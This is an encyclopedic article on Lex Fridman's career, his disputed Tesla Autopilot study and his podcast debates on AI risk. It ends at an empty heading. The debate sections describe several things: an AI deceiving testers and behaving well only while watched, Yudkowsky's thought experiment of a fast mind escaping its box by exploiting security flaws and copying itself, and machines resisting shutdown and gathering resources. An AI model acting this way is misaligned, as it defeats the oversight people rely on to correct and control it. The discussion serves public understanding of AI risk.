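# Lex Fridman on AI risk: his interviews and his optimism about artificial general intelligence

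## Fridman's research career and the start of the podcast

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist who holds a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and hosts the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often run for three hours or more. He started it in 2018 as a show about artificial intelligence. His guests have included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla, as well as researchers who think advanced AI may kill everyone. Fridman questions both groups at length and gives his own opinions, so his views on AI reach a large audience and attract much argument.

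Much of that argument depends on three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, though speakers set the threshold differently. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. A person's p(doom) is an informal estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or civilization, and people who give the same number may be thinking of different disasters and time frames. Fridman, who expects advanced AI to turn out well, put his own at about 10% in June 2025.

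### From radio networks to drivers

Fridman earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Drexel University in Philadelphia in 2010, and a doctorate there in electrical and computer engineering in 2014. One group of his papers is about how mobile radios in wireless networks should share power or move to stay in contact. His dissertation is about "active authentication", in which a computer keeps checking a user's identity from their behavior, instead of checking once as an ordinary login does. Fridman's MIT page, *Lex Fridman*, summarizes one such experiment. He and his co-authors combined ten signals, including mouse movements, keystroke timing and writing style, from 19 people in an office. Their system accepted an impostor about 0.12% of the time and rejected the rightful user about 0.22% of the time.

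According to *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, Fridman joined MIT in 2015 as a postdoctoral associate at the Center for Transportation & Logistics and later became a research scientist there. He studied driver behavior in its AgeLab. The subject was new, but the method was much the same as before, which was to record people doing something ordinary for a long time and then use machine learning to find the pattern.

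He led the lab's effort to do this on a large scale. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team fitted 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas, with a recording box in the trunk and three or four cameras. The cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument panel. The box also logged the car's position, its motion and the messages on its internal network. By the time of the paper, the team had recorded 122 drivers over 511,638 miles, producing 7.1 billion frames of video. This was too much to watch, so the team used neural networks to estimate such things as where a driver was looking. Drivers signed a consent form, and warning labels on the windows told passengers about the recording. The main drivers were paid for the time they spent on installation, maintenance and questionnaires.

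Fridman and his colleagues were cautious about automation. They thought it might be decades before most cars on the road could drive themselves, and that until then a human would still make the decisions, either by driving or by supervising the software. They were interested in how people behave when a machine does most of the work and they have to catch its mistakes.

During the same years, Fridman taught MIT courses on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and on AGI, and he put lectures online. The AGI course, 6.S099, was a special subject outside MIT's standing curriculum, as the S indicates. He also built DeepTraffic, a simulated highway where students could train cars by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward.

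The podcast grew out of that course. Its first episode, *Max Tegmark*, dates from April 2018, and Fridman opens it by saying he recorded the conversation for 6.S099. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, and Fridman introduces him as someone who has studied both the benefits and the existential risks of AI. They soon discuss the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. The show therefore covered the dangers of AGI from the start, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Fridman called it The Artificial Intelligence Podcast until 2020, when he renamed it the Lex Fridman Podcast.

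### The Tesla Autopilot study

In the spring of 2019 Fridman released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, the paper that made him known outside his field. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed on well-marked roads, but the driver has to watch and take over when it errs. Earlier research on automation suggested that people do this badly, and a Tesla owner named Josh Brown had already died when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a turning truck at high speed. Fridman and his co-authors used the MIT recordings to see whether Tesla drivers had grown careless.

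They measured what they called "functional vigilance", a driver's ability to notice the signals that matter and to judge well when to hand the driving to the machine and when to take it back. The definition is based on how drivers perform, so someone who glances away on an empty highway can still count as vigilant. To score it, annotators reviewed 18,928 moments when Autopilot disengaged. They marked each "tricky situation", one that could in theory have led to a crash, and judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. Several people annotated each tricky situation until they agreed.

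The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. According to the abstract, the annotators rated the driver functionally vigilant in all 8,729 tricky situations. In *MIT Study*, a summary of the released paper on the technology forum Slashdot, Rei gives a slightly lower count of 8,682. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these cases and reacted promptly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were listed as "other", and there were no slow or missed responses. Rei gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, so the drivers used Autopilot for about 112,500 miles.

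The paper offers two possible reasons for the result: drivers learn the system's limits by using it, and it runs into trouble often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. Rei points out that the second reason implies drivers may get worse at supervising Autopilot as it improves.

The more than 8,000 situations without a lapse came from a small number of people. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, a copy of a USA Today story about an earlier stage of the project, reports 34 volunteer owners in 22 cars. If 34 drivers show no lapse, then at the usual 95% confidence level as many as one in twelve similar drivers might still be prone to one. Most drivers also differ from these, who had volunteered and knew that a camera was pointing at their faces. One participant, commenting anonymously under Rei's summary, recalled answering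 a flyer at a Tesla service center and said the cameras came to mind perhaps 1% of the time, which is mildly reassuring but is only one driver's recollection.

The choice of footage is a bigger problem, because the annotators looked only at moments when Autopilot switched off. If a driver was reading a phone while the car got past a hazard on its own, or by luck, there was no disengagement to review and the lapse wasn't counted. The absence of crashes in the data is also weak evidence of safety, since Americans drive very roughly 90 million miles for each road death, about 800 times the distance these drivers covered on Autopilot. A group of willing owners relied on an imperfect system for a third of their driving and, when they took back control in a tricky spot, did so in good time. This shows that attentive use is possible, but not how often Tesla drivers in general fail to pay attention.

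Specialists objected quickly. Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University who studied how people work with automation, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticized its methods and small sample. Anima Anandkumar, then a director of research at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman should have put the paper through peer review before seeking press coverage. Fridman responded by blocking her on Twitter, according to the journalist Edward Niedermeyer's article in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. Niedermeyer, whom Fridman had also blocked, admits that this affected his view of the work. He invited Fridman to reply and promised to publish the response.

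Niedermeyer objected mainly to how the team recruited drivers. It had looked for them partly through online forums, and he argued that forums such as Tesla Motors Club would supply fans and shareholders, who had a reason to drive carefully for a study that might flatter the company. This is a fair point, and the bias is hard to correct for afterwards. He also objected that the team had screened some participants for criminal and driving records and given them extra training. That objection looks weaker, because the screening and training applied to people who borrowed MIT's own cars for a month. The training protocol in the 2017 paper lists Volvo's and Cadillac's systems but not Tesla's, so they probably had little effect on the Autopilot numbers. The Drive does credit the team with acknowledging that Tesla owners are unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample had no teenagers,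 and that vigilance might decline over longer periods.

On the study's MIT page, the team wrote that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance" and limited the claim to drivers in this dataset. An owners' forum thread that quotes the page omits these caveats from its title, *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*. The paper later disappeared from MIT's website, and neither Fridman's MIT page nor his personal site lists it among his publications. The paper was a preprint that no journal had accepted, so its removal was not a retraction in the usual sense.

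Two of Fridman's co-authors at MIT, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer, later also studied Autopilot disengagements, this time by measuring where drivers looked. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined drivers' glances before and after 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off in ordinary, non-critical highway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer. Most often they looked down or at the center of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 190 feet in two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road. A related study of 16 Tesla owners, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, found a 32% increase in the proportion of hands-free driving right after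 drivers turned Autopilot on.

These results undercut the popular reading of Fridman's paper, that people stay attentive with Autopilot on, because by the more direct measure they pay less attention. The results don't outright contradict his, since a driver can look away more often and still look back before anything goes wrong. That may be what happened in the cars he studied.

Musk quoted the paper on Twitter without its caveats, as The Drive complained, and invited Fridman to Tesla's headquarters for an interview, which became the podcast's eighteenth episode. CJR credits the interview with raising Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions and giving him access to Silicon Valley. His career benefited most from his least trusted paper, which is a large part of why his credentials came to be disputed.

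### What "AI researcher at MIT" means

Fridman has a real connection to MIT, though it has changed over time. Some people have questioned it online, and a 2023 Business Insider profile portrayed him as playing up the affiliation to get access to guests. After his 2015 postdoctoral post and then a research scientist post at the transportation center, he moved to an unpaid role in 2019. Accounts differ on whether he stayed at AgeLab or left it for the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The second account fits better with his later position, since by 2022 he was a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, whose director, Sertac Karaman, is an aeronautics professor. In 2024 MIT's *Research Team*, the member list of Karaman's group, included him, and the Boston Globe reported that February that MIT was paying him and that he was regularly on campus.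 MIT's press office confirmed his position to CJR in 2025, and the laboratory's staff list, *Research Staff*, still included him as a research scientist in September 2026.

So "AI researcher at MIT" is accurate, though Fridman is neither a professor nor an MIT graduate. Research scientists at MIT belong to the research staff, not the faculty. The title is also little indication of how much research he now does. An anonymous commenter in chirau's *What is Lex Fridman's association with MIT?*, an online question thread, recalls a video in which Fridman said he had been active at MIT only from 2015 to 2020, before he turned to the podcast. The account is secondhand, but it would explain why most of the work on his list dates from those years or earlier.

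Fridman lists 25 papers on his MIT page: twelve on driving, eight on wireless networks, four on recognizing users by their behavior, and one on human peripheral vision. Two of them won recognition at the main conference on human-computer interaction. One, on what six seconds of a driver's glances can predict, won a best paper award in 2017, and the other, on estimating a driver's mental load from video, received an honorable mention in 2018. This is real machine learning research, and it gives him firsthand knowledge of how people come to rely on automated systems. None of it deals with AGI or with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

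"Arguing Machines" is the closest Fridman's research comes to the question of AGI risk. It proposes a method for supervising an AI system that makes life-or-death decisions and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A second system, trained separately, does the same task, and when the two disagree, a person decides. Fridman and his co-authors tested the method on image classification and on the steering of Teslas. It is meant to catch unintentional errors. People who fear AGI worry more about a system that has its own goals and is intelligent enough to hide them from its supervisor, and Fridman has published no research on that problem.

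## What Fridman says he believes about AI

To learn what Fridman thinks about AGI, one has to listen to his show carefully, because he often argues a position to draw out a guest. In 2024 he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that superintelligence (AI better than all humans at practically every intellectual task) will almost certainly destroy humanity. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman said about an hour in that many of his disagreements were "just playing Devil's Advocate". The safest evidence is what he states as his own belief, especially in the introductions and closing remarks where he speaks alone.

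### The 10% estimate

In June 2025, Fridman put the chance that AGI, and then superintelligence, destroys all of human civilization at about 10%. "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, while asking Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his own estimate. Earlier in the interview, he had loosely defined AGI as AI at the level of a human expert in many of the main fields of work, and superintelligence as what AGI presumably soon becomes by improving itself. He set no deadline and gave no reasons for the figure, and he called p(doom) a "ridiculous" concept. If he has given another estimate, it is not widely known.

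Introducing Yampolskiy a year earlier, Fridman said that engineers who build the most advanced systems put the chance of AGI killing all humans at around 1 to 20%. Altchek, in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, rightly presented this as a description of the engineers Fridman talks to, and set it beside a study of 2,700 AI researchers that gave 5%. Fridman said only, in that introduction, that he himself was excited for the future and believed it would be a good one. Later in the conversation he argued that it would be hard to turn a capable AI into one with its own agency, and Yampolskiy asked what probability he would put on that. Fridman answered that it was "definitely not like 1 or 0%". He may have meant that he was certain of neither outcome, or that the risk was above 1%. The remark is consistent with his later 10%, but also with almost any other figure.

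In September 2026, during a public row over such estimates, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed several from people inside the field.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman, 2025 | about 10% | AI destroys human civilization | no limit |
| Engineers, as Fridman described them in 2024 | about 1–20% | AGI kills all humans | no limit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | not given |
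| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe | not given |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not given |
| Evan Hubinger, head of an alignment team at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade |

Fridman's 10% is ordinary among these estimates. Hubinger's is more alarming than Fridman's because it puts a slightly higher risk within ten years. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that fall short of extinction, so he isn't necessarily gloomier than Fridman. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is probably the right way to read Fridman's figure, a round number he offered in passing. Still, almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and someone who gives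 that figure thinks the danger is real.

### How 10% fits with optimism

At the end of the Pichai episode, Fridman told his listeners that the good paths open to humanity outnumber the bad ones, "but not by much". If he meant this as a probability, a bad future would be nearly as likely as a good one, far above his 10% estimate for doom. The two statements are consistent if most bad futures stop short of doom, as he had argued to Yampolskiy. In most of the undesirable outcomes he could think of, people survive but lose their freedom, drugged with entertainment or kept like animals in a zoo. His 10% may therefore cover only the worst part of what he fears.

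He argues for building AI anyway mainly by comparing its risks with the risks of going without it. He told Pichai that people seldom talk about the probability of doom *without* AI, although humans have plenty of other ways to destroy themselves. He thought it "very possible" that AI would make people smarter, kinder and more efficient, and would relieve the shortages that often lead to war. In that case, AI might save civilization from its other threats.

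To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without AI, other causes such as war and disease carry a 15% risk of ending civilization over some period, and that AI would cut this to 4% but add a 10% risk of its own. If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4%. The total risk with AI is then 13.6%, slightly lower than the 15% without it.

Small changes reverse the result. If AI cuts the other risks only to 6%, the total rises to 15.4%. If AI adds 12% instead of 10%, the total is 15.5%. With Fridman's own 10%, AI can't lower the total risk unless the other dangers add up to more than 10%, because even an AI that removed them all would still add its own risk. He gave Pichai no estimate of those dangers, so his argument shows that AI could make humanity safer, but not that it probably will. AI might also make the other dangers worse, as Fridman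 said in early 2026 to the machine learning researchers Sebastian Raschka and Nathan Lambert. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he warns that even "relatively dumb AI applied at scale" could destabilize civilization.

The comparison is also no argument against slowing down, because it compares having AI with not having it, and someone who wants a delay may want the same AI later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting adds 1% of risk from other causes but gives researchers time to halve AI's own risk to 5%. The total risk then falls from about 14% to just under 10%. If the researchers learn nothing from the delay, it only adds risk. Fridman's two figures don't measure how much researchers would achieve with the extra time. Yampolskiy proposes an alternative to building a superintelligence. He thinks that narrow systems, such as those that predict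 how proteins fold, can deliver most of the benefits. If he is right, much of what Fridman hopes to gain from AI doesn't require accepting the 10% risk.

In 2025 Fridman said AI had a very good chance of becoming the most important invention in history, ahead of farming, his choice at the time. He reasoned that a great invention leads to a network of others, as farming led to trade and government. He expected AI to bring driverless transport, huge gains for programmers, and education and translation that reach all eight billion people. He also hoped, with less certainty, for breakthroughs in physics that would lead to new energy sources and interstellar travel.

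By early 2026 Fridman was putting most weight on access to knowledge. He pointed out that language models had not yet caused an obvious jump in the economy, and suggested that the real growth would come slowly, as children around the world learned from them. He also expected slower progress than some forecasters did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, had by then moved its average date to 2031, and Fridman's own guess was "probably even beyond 2031".

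### Human nature, love and machines

Fridman's hopes for AI depend a good deal on his view of people. He told Yampolskiy that most humans want to do good, but that all are capable of evil and absolute power tends to bring it out. He concluded from reading history that people who did terrible things mostly believed they were doing good. For this reason, he said, he was "more afraid of humans than AI systems".

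Fridman's distrust of concentrated power complicates the usual idea of AI safety. Many people who worry about AGI want humans to keep control of it, but the few who held that control would have the kind of power he distrusts. He gave Stalin as the example of where such power leads. He took some comfort in the thought that tyrants grow less competent as they grow more cruel. Yampolskiy answered that AI surveillance would help them stay in power, and that a dictatorship might become permanent once its ruler no longer died. Fridman agreed that this was "not a great outcome".

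He talks more loosely about love and trust. In 2025 he told Pichai that he believed in the power of world leaders meeting face to face, but admitted that he had trouble explaining why and that it "just seems naive" to say so. He was more specific about a Google feature that drafts personal replies to email. It made him feel bad at first. Then he imagined a friend asking for advice about a hike, and decided that the software could collect the facts while the sender added the finishing touch, "maybe some love". He expects something similar for his own job. He said people who want to learn about a piece of history will ask an AI, but those who want to hear a human struggle with it may still listen to him. By early 2026 he hoped that the flood of low-quality AI content, or "slop", would lead people to value each other's company more.

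In these examples, AI takes over the information and humans supply the affection. A robot companion would fit that division less neatly. Fridman warned Yampolskiy that because people are lonely, flawed and moody, an AI with a nice voice could persuade them to do almost anything, on an enormous scale. Lonely people would gain the most from an artificial friend, but by Fridman's account its owner could also exploit them most easily.

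Fridman's first worry about home robots is physical safety. He said in early 2026 that robotics researchers hardly discuss it. In his view, a chatbot's mistakes may be "fun and games", but a robot that works among families for millions of minutes must almost never fail. He also thought that useful robots would take longer than companies were promising, and feared that investors would lose interest when the products didn't work. Of his opinions about machines, these are the closest to his earlier research on drivers and Autopilot.

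Fridman has strong feelings about consciousness but makes few firm claims about it. In 2024 he told Yampolskiy that he thought it was closely tied to suffering, so a machine might show that it was conscious by showing that it could suffer. But he recognized that a language model has read so much about suffering that it can fake it very convincingly, which leaves him no way to apply this criterion to a chatbot. Yampolskiy had proposed a different test, in which researchers show a machine a new optical illusion and check whether it reports the same false experience that humans have. Fridman liked this test, partly because he thinks flaws are what make living things special, but he doubted that it was enough alone.

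Fridman also asked Yampolskiy whether conscious robots should have rights, but gave no answer of his own. Yampolskiy worried that AIs with the vote could copy themselves and outvote humans. In early 2026 Fridman called human consciousness "a real miracle" and hoped that work on AI would help to explain it. He was describing what he values in people, and took no position on whether a machine could be conscious.

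### His nearer worries

Fridman told Yampolskiy that he was personally concerned about "the more near term things", and he spoke about them with more feeling than about extinction. One concern was that AI could manipulate people. He argued that an AI wouldn't need to take over robots to act in the physical world, because it could much more easily talk humans into acting for it. Another was that governments or companies could use AI to control large numbers of people. He distinguished this from Yampolskiy's main fear, an AI that deceives even its developers, because here the developers would know what their system was for.

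The worry Fridman described at greatest length is that, as people let AI systems manage more of their lives, they could gradually all come to think alike, and creativity and variety of ideas could die out. A government or a company might steer this, or it might happen "in a distributed way" with nobody in charge. He called it a slow boiling. He offered intuition and no data, but the mechanism is simple, since people who take advice from the same few systems may come to hold the same opinions.

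Fridman's comments on advertising give some indication of how far he takes the point about companies. He seems willing to accept commercial influence as long as users can see it. In 2025 he praised Google's advertising business for paying for free services, and asked Pichai when ads would come to its AI search and how to keep them from annoying people. When Lambert predicted in early 2026 that ads would eventually pay for chatbots, Fridman was dismayed and hoped for a very clear line between ads and answers.

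In the same conversation, Fridman said that economists may be right that new work will replace the old, but that each lost job means a person suffers, and that large-scale job losses are "a real tragedy". His 10% figure doesn't cover any of this, because civilization could survive it.

### Open models, regulation and a pause

Fridman's best-developed policy view is about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. In 2024 he read Yampolskiy a statement by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that open research and open source are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks. Yampolskiy agreed that this had been true of ordinary software, which improves when many people test it. But he said AI was changing from a tool, which does what its user asks, into an agent, which chooses its own steps toward a goal. He said that publishing an agent would hand weapons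 to psychopaths, and that it would be unsafe even if the agent's makers had made it friendly, because someone else could undo their work.

Fridman replied that AI at the time was nothing like a nuclear weapon, because a country either has such a weapon or doesn't, while AI improves gradually. He argued that if models are open while they are still harmless, many people can study how they go wrong and develop defenses before much is at stake. For example, researchers could study an open model that deceives a little and learn how to prevent the deception. Yampolskiy objected that this sets a bad precedent, because after three harmless releases everyone will assume that the fourth is harmless too. Fridman answered that people are not bound by what they did before and can stop when they see danger.

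His answer works only for models that haven't been released yet. Developers can't take back the last model released before the alarm from the people who have downloaded it, so the case for openness depends on someone recognizing the dangerous model in advance. It also depends on how capable the models are, which has changed since 2024, when Fridman told Yampolskiy that he had seen no significant damage from intelligent AI systems. By September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps in autonomy, cyber capability" within a single year, which makes Yampolskiy's point about agents stronger than when he made it.

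Although Fridman was partly playing devil's advocate in 2024, his support for open models looks sincere. In the early 2026 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave "huge props" to Mark Zuckerberg for saying that open source matters. He also predicted, half in jest, that humans would win a war against the machines, probably with the help of open-source models on their own computers. His distrust of concentrated power is a more serious reason for his support, since an AI that anyone can run is harder for a dictator or a company to monopolize. Lambert defended open models on practical grounds. Training one costs between $1 million and $100 million, which many people around the world can raise, so he thought a US ban would fail unless the country cut itself off from the global internet.

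In 2024, Fridman's position on regulation was to wait for evidence. Once an AI system dramatically demonstrates that it could do a lot of damage, he said, "everybody wakes up", governments regulate and engineers build defenses. He expects people to respond to danger in time because he thinks they usually have. Until then he would treat AI like cars, where society accepts some deaths in return for large benefits and keeps trying to reduce the number of deaths. His own remarks reveal two weaknesses in this plan. Congress is one of the institutions that would have to act quickly, but he told Yampolskiy that its cluelessness about technology was "heartbreaking". And the harm he describes at greatest length is the slow drift of human thought, which would never produce the dramatic event he is waiting for.

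In 2024, Fridman allowed that AI safety might prove so difficult that development would have to stop completely. He called this "also a possibility", though he added that companies ought to want to build safe systems anyway. Yampolskiy wanted development paused until developers could explain, predict and control what they were making, even if that meant a permanent pause. Fridman asked whether anyone could define those conditions precisely enough to use, and did not say whether he would support a pause if they could.

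## His arguments with guests who expect catastrophe

Fridman has defended his optimism against several guests who think AI may well kill everyone. He did so most fully in a 2024 interview with Yampolskiy, in which the two talked for more than two hours and kept returning to the same few disagreements.

### Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine"

Fridman began his podcast interview with Yampolskiy by asking how likely superintelligence was to destroy civilization within a hundred years. Yampolskiy said that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He argued that a bank can replace a stolen credit card number, but nobody could replace humanity. Developers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever made without a single fatal bug, and keep it free of them for a century or more while it learned, rewrote itself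 and people tried to misuse it. In his introduction, Fridman gave Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of doom as 99.99%, with many more nines after it.

Yampolskiy doesn't think testing can solve this. A test may catch an AI lying, but it can't rule out that the AI will lie later, when it knows nobody is testing it or when its situation has changed. Fridman suggested verifiers, software that watches an AI and warns people if it behaves strangely. Yampolskiy answered that a verifier is also software, so something else has to verify it, and so on without end. More effort can raise confidence to 99.9% but never to 100%, and a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century will eventually encounter a case that verification missed.

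### Fridman's four objections

Fridman was partly playing devil's advocate, so when he lost one of these exchanges, he wasn't always defending something he believed. But he called it a "fundamental belief" that people find defenses once they see a danger, and he made the same point to Pichai a year later.

Fridman first argued that AI improves step by step, so engineers who work with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, get a sense of what GPT-5 will do. They may not foresee the exact risks, but they will foresee the kinds of risk and can prepare. Yampolskiy replied that nobody can list a model's abilities before training it. He imagined a model that becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run, without anyone finding out until testing begins at the end. Even then, he said, testers would find only the abilities they thought to look for, just as someone who can multiply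 20-digit numbers mentally may seem ordinary until somebody asks.

Fridman rightly followed up by asking how a model's hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude more dangerous than its known ones, and Yampolskiy gave no example. A company can also test a model during training instead of waiting until the end. Yampolskiy's reply shows that developers can't predict exactly what they will get, but Fridman hadn't claimed they could. His reply becomes much stronger if a model can recognize a test and behave well until the test is over, because even perfectly gradual progress could then give no warning.

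Fridman's "fundamental belief" is the basis of his wait-and-see position on regulation. He complained that AI safety had no clear illustrations of the danger, so engineers didn't know what to defend against. Once they knew, he expected projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Yampolskiy had collected examples of AI accidents until there were too many to keep up with, and he thought they worked like vaccines, with small harms getting society used to harm. In his example, an AI accident kills 12 people, somebody points out that smoking kills far more, and research carries on. Fridman answered that the manner of death matters, and that people would not accept murders by an AI the way they accept accidents from automation.

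Fridman has more historical support here than Yampolskiy allowed. In 1937 a toxic medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and within a year Congress required drug makers to show that a new product was safe before selling it. A small disaster can therefore lead to strict rules, but it has to come early enough for defenders to use the warning before a large one. Yampolskiy doubts they would have enough time. He argues that ten times the computing power reliably produces a better model, while giving a safety institute ten times the money doesn't produce ten times the safety. The answer depends on how much time passes between the first serious harm and a fatal one, which neither man can settle by appealing to human nature.

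Fridman also pointed out that people have always been afraid of new technology. He recommended Louis Anslow's Pessimists Archive, which documents more than a century of alarm about robots and automation. Yampolskiy replied by distinguishing tools from agents. A gun needs a person to fire it, he said, but a pit bull can decide to attack. He added that robots didn't exist when people feared them a hundred years ago, whereas major companies are now spending billions to build them.

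Yampolskiy wins this exchange because any record people can read today contains only dangers humanity survived, though a long record of false alarms is still a good reason to distrust alarm in general. Fridman also weakened his own objection later in the interview, when he wondered whether history offered any parallel to keeping a future system from escaping human control and said, "I don't think so, right?"

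Fridman argued that the AI of 2024 was a set of tools with no agency, and that current designs and training methods didn't seem to support a system that makes its own decisions and deceives everyone about them. He dismissed much of the AI companies' talk about superintelligence as marketing. He also doubted that a company would want to build a system it couldn't control, because it couldn't profit from one. Yampolskiy pointed out that the companies said they were building superintelligence and employed teams to control it. He said each company gains by moving slightly faster than its rivals, even if the race is bad for everyone.

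Fridman described the systems that existed at the time more accurately, and Yampolskiy conceded that they lacked agency, adding "not yet". Trying to build something doesn't show that it is close, either. But Fridman was making a case about the long term, where what companies are trying to build matters more than what they have built. When he suggested that the difference might be decades instead of years, Yampolskiy said he could accept that. Fridman replied that decades would give researchers time to develop safety tools, which is a better argument than GPT-4's lack of agency.

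### Does near-certain doom follow?

Yampolskiy is right that a constant risk, however small, adds up. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of destroying civilization each year, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 99.99% chance of doom within the century would require a yearly risk of about 8.8%. But if the risk falls fast enough, the total never comes close to certainty. For example, if it starts at 5% and halves every year as people learn, the total risk over unlimited time is just under 10%, about the same as Fridman's estimate.

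Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate that superintelligence will destroy civilization depends on perfect safety being impossible, the yearly risk staying high, and some of the inevitable bugs being fatal. His argument that nobody can prove a complex system safe doesn't support the last two assumptions. Nobody can prove an airliner perfectly safe either, yet almost every flight lands safely. His argument that superintelligence is unpredictable even weakens his estimate, because if nobody can foresee what it will do, nobody can be 99.99% sure that it will destroy civilization.

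Near the end he acknowledged some of this himself, saying, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before." He listed ways he might be wrong, such as a new kind of AI that avoids the problems of neural networks, or a catastrophe that stops the production of advanced chips. He also accepted that a superintelligence might be only five times smarter than people, though he thought even that could be enough to dominate them. His warning applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, and he wants nobody to. The argument shows that betting on permanent control is dangerous, which is enough to challenge an optimist, but it doesn't justify his near-certainty of catastrophe.

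### Yudkowsky and the slow aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The Lex Fridman Podcast's episode page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, links to "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons to expect disaster.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first try with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Scientists can usually make mistakes and try again. The founders of AI in the 1950s badly underestimated how hard it was, but they lost only time. Researchers can also fail as often as they like with weaker systems. But once an AI is much smarter than people, he argued, the first failure to align it kills everyone, so nobody gets to learn from the mistake.

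Fridman asked whether researchers could learn how to align stronger AI systems by studying weaker ones. Yudkowsky doubted that the lessons would carry over, because a stronger system may differ in important ways, including its ability to deceive. He also doubted that AI could do the alignment research for people. Developers train models on human approval, so if people can't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, the training rewards whichever sounds more convincing.

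The strength of this argument depends on how much changes between the last harmless system and the first lethal one. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope disputed that there would be a sharp break between them in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to Yudkowsky's appearance on another podcast. Pope described progress toward general AI as "fast, but smooth" and expected existing alignment techniques to keep working, with ordinary engineering problems along the way. Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had expected a clearer breakthrough, and had not quite expected a system like GPT-4 on the border of general intelligence. Smoother progress makes useful practice on earlier systems more likely, but doesn't guarantee that it will transfer to lethal ones.

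The conversation went wrong when Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box connected to the internet of an alien civilization, and thinking so fast that the aliens seemed almost frozen. He wanted Fridman to feel how large an advantage speed and intelligence would give him. Fridman first thought about how to persuade the aliens to let him out. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would seem very slow to Fridman, and that finding a flaw in the aliens' computer security and copying himself out would be quicker. Then he asked what Fridman would change in the alien world if he found something terrible there, such as factory farming. Fridman kept returning to whether he would want to take control at all, and to the harm he might do by accident.

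That was partly a misreading. The experiment was about what a fast mind *could* do to slow ones, and a prisoner's unwillingness to do harm doesn't affect that. But Fridman's reluctance also pointed to a gap in the argument, since being able to take over a world doesn't give anyone a reason to. Yudkowsky fills the gap with an argument Fridman had discussed with Tegmark in 2018, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. He adds that it also gives the machine a reason to gather resources. He didn't explain this clearly enough for people who were new to the subject.

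Fridman made a stronger objection late in the conversation, when he argued that models learn from human writing and so may pick up something deeply human. Yudkowsky answered that a system trained to predict what people write is like an actor who can play a human without being one. This shows that human data doesn't guarantee human values, but the data could still contribute some. The image of a mind among aliens makes it easy to assume from the start that it contributes none.

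People who follow alignment research argued about the episode online, mostly under pseudonyms, so their comments can't be treated as a survey of experts. Several thought that Fridman missed the point and changed the subject whenever Yudkowsky was close to making it. Others blamed Yudkowsky for assuming too much knowledge and for sticking with an analogy that had stopped working. They largely agreed that Fridman had given him time and a huge audience. Fridman ended the conversation by thanking Yudkowsky and saying he hoped they would talk again.

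### Tegmark, Russell and Bostrom

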